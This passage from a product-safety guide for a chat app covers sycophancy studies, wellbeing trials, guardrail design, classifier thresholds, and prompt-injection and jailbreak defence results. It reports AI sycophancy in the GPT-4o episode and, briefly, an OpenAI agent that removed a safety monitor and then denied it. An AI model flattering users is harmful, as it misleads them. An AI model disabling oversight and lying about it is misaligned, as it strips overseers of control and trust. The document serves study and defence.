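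OpenAI then announced changes to its launch process. Behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, can now block a launch even when the A/B test results look good. OpenAI will also add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. Some updates will go through an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users give direct feedback before release.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe a clearer warning. The candidate, called HH inside the company, was one of a handful that reached A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily, a measure OpenAI was still trying to raise that October. But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.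 Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion never became a formal finding.

The accounts also differ on how much the rollback fixed. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG, was one of the updates Sam Altman had called too sycophantic, and that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If a company compares each version only with the one before, its product can get worse in small steps that each look acceptable. The chat app's team should also compare each new version with a fixed standard, such as a set of conversations in which clinicians have marked the replies that flatter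 too much.

A sycophancy test was feasible at the time. OpenAI had begun work on one, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Why approval misleads

Experiments suggest that the A/B testers' liking for HH was not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people (a 2025 preprint covered two of them, with 1,604). In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

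People who got sycophantic replies felt 25 percent more in the right in the live chats and 43 to 62 percent more in the imagined disputes. They were also 10 to 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one.

Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and rated their own likelihood of returning 13 percent higher. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so the chat app's company can't solve the problem by adding a survey question about whether the app is honest.

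*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers tested one model with no instructions (the ordinary version) and with instructions to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or "objective", which meant putting accuracy before agreement. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. But the objective version scored lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

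The ratings had little relation to accuracy. In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model towards wrong answers. The objective version ended up with 81.9 percent correct, the ordinary version with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7 percent.

The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, the "sycophantic" chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the chatbot it was compared with was critical of users. Both papers therefore found that people rate a frank model below an ordinary one. Naveed and Fain add that extra flattery may not raise ratings further, perhaps because the ordinary model already agrees with users so often. On one set of questions it took the user's side 71.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. But their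 study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

An update that makes the chat app's model more honest may therefore lose an A/B test against the current version. Some of the loss may come from tone. The objective version's instructions also told the model to skip unnecessary praise and push back directly, so Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. The team should try a version that disagrees warmly before it concludes that users won't accept disagreement. Making a sycophantic model sound less warm is unlikely to help, because Cheng and colleagues found that a warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were.

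These experiments tested single replies or short conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions.

People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). It may be even smaller in everyday use, because Ibrahim and colleagues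 chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise and flattery could do the most harm.

The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, and people's general emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three chatbots. A company that tracked only those two measures would have missed the change. Letting users choose the chatbot's personality would not have prevented it either, because when 500 people in a separate test tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

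### What the OpenAI and MIT studies can say about cause

Before the HH episode, OpenAI and MIT had looked for effects on wellbeing with a survey of ChatGPT users and a month-long trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from very heavy users of voice mode. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Automated analysis of more than three million conversations showed that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

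The survey can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone, because people who already preferred chatbots to company may have used it most. It also reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. A maker that surveys its own users should check whether the survey reaches the people who use the feature being studied before interpreting the results.

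The trial could provide stronger evidence about cause because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. The nine groups had about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

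Random assignment allows a fair comparison between these groups, but not every result came from such a comparison:

- **Voice and text.** Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. But the type of chatbot may itself have affected how long people used it, and adjusting for something that happens after the assignment can create differences or hide them. In the revised paper, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effects from the assigned conditions. With about 330 people each for text and the two voices, the trial could still have missed an effect as small as the one that Ibrahim and colleagues found.
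- **Before and after.** On average, participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether the same would have happened without it. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group with no chatbot.
- **Heavy use.** Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes among the heaviest users. To find out, a company could ask heavy users to volunteer for a trial and randomly give half of them a daily time limit.

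Another problem is that about 61 percent of the people recruited did not complete the trial, and those who found the app upsetting or dull may have been more likely to leave. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* also reports that both studies excluded people who said they were under 18 and covered only English conversations with participants in the United States. The results therefore provide little evidence about teenagers, who are among the users the chat app's maker should worry about most.

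### Hazards that nobody should test on users

It would be wrong for the company to switch off its crisis response for half of the users in crisis to measure how much it helps, because some of them might die. It would be just as wrong to encourage a user's delusion to see how severe it becomes. A trial of two different crisis responses can be ethical if clinicians honestly disagree about which is better and both responses show the crisis line.

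Researchers can study milder hazards if they limit the danger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that they asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress. Naveed and Fain confined their sycophantic chatbots to three harmless policy topics. Participants should have the same protections as red-teamers, and an independent ethics board should approve the plan first, as boards did for these experiments.

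Phang and colleagues, four of whom worked at OpenAI, write that platforms should tell users about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and include only those who opt in. A typical A/B test doesn't give users that choice, so the chat app's company should not use one to find out whether a warmer personality makes people dependent.

Clinicians can play the person in crisis when a hazard is too dangerous to test on users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT lab also tested GPT-5, in simulated mental health crises, and found that it had improved significantly but was still weak in its replies to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

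Clinicians are scarce, so Petri or a similar tool can play most of the users, as in red-teaming. For the chat app, clinicians could write 20 characters for the tool to play across several simulated weeks, then check a sample of the transcripts for realism. Both methods show only what the app says, not whether a real person would have called the crisis line, so the company still needs to learn from what happens after release.

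### A test plan for the chat app

Suppose the new version has a longer memory as well as the warmer personality. The team could test it in this order:

1. Clinicians and simulated users try the crisis, delusion and dependence cases.
2. Researchers hold moderated sessions with 20 adults.
3. Three hundred trusted testers use the version for two weeks and keep a diary. Their instructions ask about flattery and about pressure to keep talking.
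4. Consenting users take part in a four-week randomised trial of the new version against the current one.
5. If the version passes, the company runs a small A/B test as the start of a staged release.

In the trial, the company should pair each measure of liking with a measure of welfare:

| Measure of liking | Measure of welfare beside it |
|---|---|
| How highly users rate the advice | Whether they are glad a week later that they followed it |
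| How well the app understands them | How satisfied they are with their friends and family |
| How often they come back | Whether they have tried to cut down and failed |
| How sure they feel after a conversation about a dispute | Whether they can state the other person's side fairly |

The team can measure loneliness, contact with others, dependence and problematic use with the questionnaires from the OpenAI and MIT trial, which would let it compare its results with the trial's.

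Ibrahim and colleagues detected an effect in three weeks, but they don't know whether it would grow or level off over months. The chat app's trial should therefore last four weeks, with a follow-up questionnaire after three months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so a company working at that pace could fit a four-week trial between major updates. It could not run a trial for every small change, so it should save them for changes to personality, memory or voice.

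The trial needs plenty of heavy users, people who are lonely at the start, and people who think of the app as a friend, a group that did worse in the OpenAI and MIT trial. It should also include voice users and speakers of the app's main languages. The company should screen out people in crisis and direct them to help. Teenagers should take part only after the adult results look safe, and only with their own consent and a parent's.

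A common rule of thumb is that each version needs 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations, to give the number of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the company needs 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 people per version at the end of the trial. If a fifth drop out, it has to recruit 500. Heavy users need a separate analysis, so a trial of two versions needs 500 heavy users and 500 others for each version, or 2,000 people in total.

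**Results that would stop the launch.** The company should write these down before it sees any data:

- In role play or simulation, the app gives a person in crisis details that could help them hurt themselves.
- Expert or trusted testers report that the version feels wrong, and nobody has yet found out why.
- The version flatters users more than the fixed standard allows.
- The trial can't rule out that dependence among heavy users has risen by 0.2 standard deviations or more.

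The last rule is stricter than requiring "no significant difference". With 400 heavy users per version, the margin of error is about 0.14. If their measured dependence were 0.1 higher with the new version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.24. That result would not be significant in a conventional test, and a product team might report that the trial found no harm. Under the rule, the launch stops because 0.24 is above the limit.

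Under this strict rule, a version that made no difference to dependence would still fail about one time in five, and applying the rule to eight measures would stop many harmless updates. The company should therefore apply it only to one or two measures chosen in advance, and investigate a bad result on any other measure. If the version fails narrowly, the team can change it or run a larger trial, but should not approve it just because users rated it higher.

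## Choosing the guardrails

By this stage the chat app's team has a list of failures and can think of several fixes for most of them. Product safety has a settled order of preference among fixes, and ISO/IEC set it out in three steps. The maker first tries to design the hazard out of the product, then guards against what remains, and warns users only about what is left after that.

### Remove, guard, then warn

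The texting tool can send a private message to the wrong contact. The company could design this hazard out by having the app draft the message and open it in the phone's own messaging app, where the user picks the recipient. If the company wants to keep one-tap sending, it can add a guard, such as showing the recipient's full name and photo and holding the message for ten seconds so the user can cancel. It could also add a written warning asking users to check the name.

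Removing a hazard protects all users from it, including children and people who are tired or distressed. A guard protects people only when it works, and a warning protects them only when they read it, believe it and know what to do.

That is why a line saying the AI "can make mistakes" comes last. It appears under every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. It also relies on users to catch errors, when they asked because they didn't know the answer. It would be irrelevant in the painkiller example, since Thursday's answer contained no mistake. Specific warnings are more useful. For example, a note that a shop last confirmed its opening hours in March shows the user what to check and why.

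The first step isn't always possible. The company can't eliminate the danger of overdose answers by removing all knowledge of doses, because the parent of the feverish child needs that knowledge.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Some developers start by removing dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't easily produce information it never learned. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the files needed to run it) it planned to publish. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

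The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. Attackers could also use a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot made its cuts only in that later training, the base may have kept what it learned earlier.

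Moonshot still had a good reason to work on the data. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it. K3's existing safeguards had also done little. When British and American government institutes tested K3, it helped them develop exploits "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

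This guardrail also limits legitimate users, such as security staff who attack their own systems to find vulnerabilities. It suits abilities a product never needs. The chat app's company rents its model and can't change the training data, but it can choose a supplier whose model is weak at things its users have no reason to ask for.

### Training the model's behaviour

Developers traditionally trained models to judge a request and then either answer in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this can be. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

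Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to make its reply safe instead of guessing what the user intends. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is one multiplied by the other. With invented scores, the user in crisis who asks about painkillers might get these replies:

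| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Concern, the crisis line and an offer to keep talking, with no amount | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation. The flat refusal also scores poorly, since the helpfulness score counts support for the user's wellbeing as well as a direct answer.

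Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the method gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear. Human reviewers found its replies more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent of the time, and rated the two about equally safe. The remaining failures also tended to be less severe. Among GPT-5's unsafe replies to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent for o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

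In the controlled comparison, however, the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The four categories in the results (wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information) don't include self-harm, so they are only indirect evidence about the user in crisis. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that adds explanations and safer alternatives to refusals.

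Training is slow and needs expertise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Training can also have side effects, such as the flattery introduced by the GPT-4o update. Although training changes the product's design, it only makes bad replies less likely, so a grave hazard still needs another guardrail.

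### Detailed rules or good judgment

Whoever trains or instructs a model has to decide how much to spell out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules from its Model Spec in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

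The painkiller example supports this, because a model has to connect Thursday's question with Monday's message to detect the danger. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Spec has a section on how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to interpret what people want.

Judgment can also turn into paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will regret as the user's decision. In the chat app, if the user wants to send the text to her former partner at three in the morning, the model could ask whether she would rather wait until after breakfast, and then let her choose.

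OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had made the case for explicit rules seven months earlier. It argued that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs are right, and that people outside the company could not debate where the limits should be if the only rule were "be helpful and safe". Written rules also help outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a bug, and they help a model that has only the conversation to go on and little information about the user's life.

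OpenAI's new Spec shifts the balance away from rules but keeps firm limits. Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and later denied it.

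The chat app's company needs its own short version, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on writing one. The company could use fixed rules where the harm is grave and the right reply hardly varies, such as always showing the crisis line to someone who mentions suicide. Judgment will work better for responding to the widower's grief. The examples should come from hard cases, such as a user who was in crisis three weeks ago and now asks what dose of medicine to give her feverish son.

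### System prompts and classifiers

The system prompt is the quickest guardrail to change, so it suits emergencies such as GPT-4o's flattery. It is also easy to write, although the model has to process it with each of the app's 200 million weekly messages. It is weak protection against severe harms because the model may stop following an instruction in a long conversation, or a user may get around it through role-play.

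Classifiers work outside the model, so a user who gets around the model's own safeguards still has to get past them. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply. The app must either hold the reply until the output check finishes or risk withdrawing words that the user has already read. Classifiers can misclassify slang, fiction and sarcasm. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably miss the same messages, so adding a second one may help less than the company expects.

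Instead of building its own classifier, a small firm can use an open-weight one, such as Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and run it on its own computers without sending users' messages to another firm. Llama Guard comes with a set list of harm categories. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the company writes, so the company can change its definition of a crisis without retraining the model, but each check takes more computing. The chat app could have a small classifier screen every message and pass the doubtful ones to gpt-oss-safeguard. The company would still have to test both on its users' languages and slang, and decide how readily each should flag a message.

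### Routing sensitive conversations to another model

A company can also send a difficult message to a model that handles it better. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models take longer to think before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

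OpenAI began testing the system that September, and users reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Users had already protested in August about GPT-5's automatic choice of models. Fortune (2025) reported that some missed older models that had served them as therapists, friends or romantic partners. People who rely on a model like this may be especially likely to tell it about their distress, so routing may upset some of the users it is meant to protect.

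Reasoning models are slower and usually cost more per reply, but the chat app would need one for only a small share of its messages. The bigger risk is that the router misses a crisis or switches back too early, as the crisis classifier could after a remark about dinner. The app should therefore keep the stronger model on for the rest of the conversation and pass it the earlier messages. It should also tell the user about the switch without being asked.

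### Limits on memory, tools and session length

Nobody can leak or misuse information that the company doesn't store. If the app deleted personal details after a month, a controlling partner who got hold of the phone would find much less. But users would have to repeat themselves, and the app might delete a warning sign. The company can reduce this conflict by storing less about the warning sign. The classifier can catch Thursday's question using only the date of the last crisis response, so the app doesn't need to keep what the user wrote.

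Limits on tools work in the same way. The chat app can't spend money, so no trick can make it empty a bank account. The company gives up a feature that competitors may offer. It should weigh that loss against the harm the tool could cause before building it, because users will object if the company later removes the tool.

ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. These are easy to ignore, but a strict time limit could cut off the widower in the middle of a story or a user in a crisis. The chat app could use reminders for most people, let users set their own firm limits, and keep any limit from interrupting the crisis response.

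The company can also limit how much users can adjust the app's personality. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Simo warns that personalisation would stop being helpful if it meant only telling people what they wanted to hear. The app could let users choose a brisk or gentle tone, but not a setting that makes it always agree.

### Confirmation and human review

Confirmation gives the user a last chance to stop an action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set rules for what the agents may do alone, with a separate check before the agents act. In ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, actions that need approval pause until the user reviews them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

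When an app asks for too many confirmations, people start to approve them without reading. In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent taking 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user 720 times. The chat app should ask for confirmation only before actions the user can't undo, such as sending a text, and should show exactly what will happen.

Human reviewers can understand a situation that software has misclassified, and they can decide whether to contact someone outside the app. But they are the slowest and most expensive guardrail, and users lose some privacy when a stranger reads their messages. Reviewers see only what a classifier flags or a user reports, so they don't make up for a classifier that misses most crises. The company should reserve them for the few decisions where a wrong automatic action could hurt someone, such as alerting a user's relative.

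### Keeping the work from blocking development

If every change needs the same long review, product teams will resent it and look for ways around it. The company can sort changes by the worst harm they could contribute to:

| Review | Which changes | What happens | Who may accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Those with no plausible route to a serious or grave harm, such as a new colour scheme | A short form and the automated regression tests; half an hour | The feature's product manager |
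| Standard | Those that put a tested component in a new place, such as the crisis banner on tablets | A safety engineer updates the FMEA table and checks the result; one day | The head of product |
| Full | Those that affect crisis handling, memory, personality, protections for minors or what the app can do in the world | Hazard analysis, red-teaming and sometimes a user trial; ten days of staff time or more | A named executive who is not responsible for the launch date |

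Suppose the company makes 60 changes in three months, of which 45 get a light review, 12 a standard one and 3 a full one. The reviews take about 45 working days in total, compared with 600 if every change got a full review.

Tested components also save time. If one team maintains the crisis banner, other teams can add it to their features without designing their own. They still have to check that it works in the new setting, since someone talking to the app with the phone in a pocket won't see a banner.

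Safety staff should join while a feature is still being designed. For example, making a memory feature pass the date of the last crisis response to the classifier is a small addition at the design stage. After launch, the same change could require rebuilding the database and asking users for new permissions.

There is little direct evidence that tiered review saves time at AI companies, and the best evidence comes from ordinary software. Google's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of software professionals, found that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be poor at delivering software. It found no evidence that more formal approval led to fewer failed changes. But frequent failures may lead companies to add approvals, and a failed change in the survey meant something like an outage, not an injured user. The survey supports light reviews for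 low-risk changes, but it doesn't justify skipping the full review of a new memory feature.

The main objection to fast tracks is that people abuse them. A team with a deadline has an incentive to describe its feature as minor, or to split a large change into several small ones. Even honest teams can misjudge the risk of a change, as OpenAI did with the separate parts of the GPT-4o update. Medical devices have a similar fast track in the United States, where a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale can usually skip clinical trials. DePuy's ASR hip implant took this route, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

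The company can make the review levels harder to abuse by assigning them with factual questions, such as "Does this change what the app remembers?" A safety engineer from outside the team can recheck one in ten light reviews, chosen at random. Changes that ship together should also get one review as a package, at least at the level of the riskiest change. If a change that had a light review later hurts someone, similar changes should get a fuller review from then on.

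### Four hazards and their guardrails

For four of the chat app's hazards, the company might choose as follows:

| Hazard | Guardrails | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The app gives overdose information to a user in crisis | The classifier receives the date of the last crisis response; a stronger model takes over, leaves out amounts and gives the crisis line | Parents need facts about doses, so the company can't remove them. The date covers the gap between conversations, which a classifier that reads one conversation would miss. |
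| The app sends a private message to the wrong person | The app only writes a draft, and the user sends it from the phone's messaging app | This takes the choice of recipient away from the app and costs the user a few taps. A confirmation would depend on a tired user reading it. |
| The app reinforces a user's delusion | A model trained to disagree kindly; a classifier that reads the whole conversation and can trigger routing | Each reply may look harmless, so a filter on single messages would miss the pattern. A system prompt alone may not hold in a long conversation. |
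| The app shows a user's confidences to a controlling partner | The app deletes personal details after a month and asks for a passcode before showing the rest | Nobody can read what the company no longer stores. The passcode comes second because the partner may know it. |

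## Setting how strict a guardrail is

The chat app's crisis classifier scores each user's conversations, and the company chooses the score at which the app acts, called the threshold. With a lower threshold, the app catches more people in crisis but also flags more people who are fine. A better classifier can reduce both missed crises and false alarms, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

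### Two settings for the crisis classifier

*Sensitivity* is the share of people in crisis that the classifier flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of everyone else that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged people who are in crisis.

At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 percent, 15,000 of the app's ten million weekly users are in crisis and 9,985,000 are not. Suppose the team is considering two settings:

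| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| People in crisis found | 13,500 | 11,250 |
| People in crisis missed | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| Other people flagged | 99,850 | 9,985 |
| Precision | 12% | 53% |

About seven in eight flags at the low threshold are wrong, even though it flags 90 percent of people in crisis and only 1 percent of everyone else. People who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to 1, so that 1 percent is a far larger group than the 90 percent. If crises were half as common, precision at this setting would fall to about 6 percent, although the classifier would be no worse.

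These rates are per user per week, not per message. The average user sends 20 messages a week, so if the classifier scored each message separately, wrongly flagging about 0.05 percent of harmless messages would give 1 percent of users a false alarm each week.

### The response decides which setting is better

With the low threshold instead of the high one, the app finds 2,250 more people in crisis but also flags 89,865 more people who are not in crisis, or about 40 for each extra person found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the app does when it flags someone.

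If the app only adds a crisis line below its usual answer, the low threshold is clearly better. Forty people see a crisis line they don't need, and the parent of the feverish child still gets the dosage information. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a similar response, a banner with helplines, as *protecting well being of users* describes.

If a flag sent the police to the user's home, neither setting would be acceptable. Even at the high threshold, police would visit almost 10,000 people a week who were not in crisis. These visits can frighten people, reveal a private conversation to their family or turn violent.

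Human review falls between the two. At five minutes per flag, the company would need about 236 full-time reviewers with the low threshold and 44 with the high one. With only 44 reviewers, the low threshold would create a backlog, and people in real danger would wait behind false alarms, such as quoted song lyrics.

The company can set a different threshold for each action. For example, the app could show the crisis line at a low score, switch to a stronger model at a higher one, and send the conversation to a reviewer at a higher one still.

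### A formula for choosing the threshold

A simple formula makes the trade explicit:

**Total cost = (missed harms × cost of a miss) + (wrongful blocks × cost of a wrongful block)**

The team works this out for each setting and picks the one with the lowest total. If a wrongful flag counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as *m* units, the low threshold totals 1,500*m* + 99,850 and the high one totals 3,750*m* + 9,985. The totals are equal when *m* is about 40, so the low threshold is better if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

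The weight given to a miss should reflect only the harm that the response would have prevented. If showing a crisis line changes the outcome for one person in 500, failing to show it counts as one five-hundredth of the harm on average. Improving the response can therefore matter more than improving the classifier.

If the classifier's score is a reliable probability *p* that a person is in crisis, the same reasoning gives a threshold for acting on that score. Acting has an expected benefit of *pm* and an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the app should act when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *m*). That threshold is 2.4 percent for *m* = 40 and 0.1 percent for *m* = 1,000. When *m* is 1,000, the threshold is lower than the 0.15 percent rate among all users, so the company should put a permanent link to the crisis line on the screen instead of waiting for a flag.

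That conclusion is reasonable, but the formula assumes that every wrongful flag does equal harm. People stop noticing things that are always there, so a hundred unneeded banners may do more than a hundred times the damage of one.

A more serious problem is that the formula allows any harm to be traded off against minor inconveniences. If the team set *m* at 30, the formula would select the high threshold, which would miss 2,250 more crises a week but spare other people a banner. Some harms should not be traded off this way. For a grave harm, the company can first set a limit, such as a sensitivity of at least 90 percent, and use the formula only to choose among settings that meet it.

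The formula also doesn't account for which users get the false alarms. Suppose 500,000 of the app's users write in a dialect that the classifier often misreads, and it wrongly flags 8 percent of them. The overall false alarm rate could still be 1 percent, but these users, who make up a twentieth of the total, would get about 40 percent of the wrongful flags. Heavy users are also more likely to be wrongly flagged when the classifier scores each message separately. At a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent per message, someone like the widower who sends 400 messages in a week has about an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful flag that week.

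### Why a second guardrail helps less than expected

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 percent of crises and the app acts when either one flags. Together they miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, only if their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. In the chat app, adding a second classifier with independent errors would cut the number of missed people from 1,500 to 150.

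Two classifiers' misses are rarely independent. Suppose 8 percent of people in crisis express themselves too indirectly for either classifier to detect, and each classifier misses about 2 percent of the rest at random. Each then misses about 10 percent overall, and both miss just over 8 percent. Among 15,000 people in crisis, the first classifier would miss about 1,500, and the second would find only about 300 of them.

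If two classifiers each have a 1 percent false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, a company that acts on a flag from either one will wrongly flag almost 2 percent of users. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Requiring agreement works better when the first classifier is set to be oversensitive. For example, a classifier that uses little compute could catch 95 percent of crises and wrongly flag 5 percent of other cases. A second classifier that uses more compute could then examine only the flagged cases, catching 95 percent of the real crises among them and wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. If the errors are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which combines the better figure from each setting in the first table. The real figures would be worse because some messages, such as song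 lyrics about suicide, would probably fool both classifiers.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its 2026 report on the model's safety tests, includes results for an extra layer of defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding probes to detect hidden instructions reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26 percent to 2.05 percent.

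The probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31. If every attempt had had the same independent 2.05 percent chance of success, the attacker would have got through at least once in nearly all 40. The successes must have clustered in certain scenarios, which suggests that the model and the probes tend to fail in the same ones.

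Layers are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information, as the chat app's classifier and its record of the last crisis response do.

### What classifiers achieve in practice

Anthropic has measured both kinds of error for classifiers that protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It built the classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded in automated tests of the first version. It also reports that this version required 23.7 percent more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

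The successor adds much less computing, about 1 percent according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on live traffic in the first week after deployment. The successor also uses two stages, the second of which needs more computing than the first. The first stage includes a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

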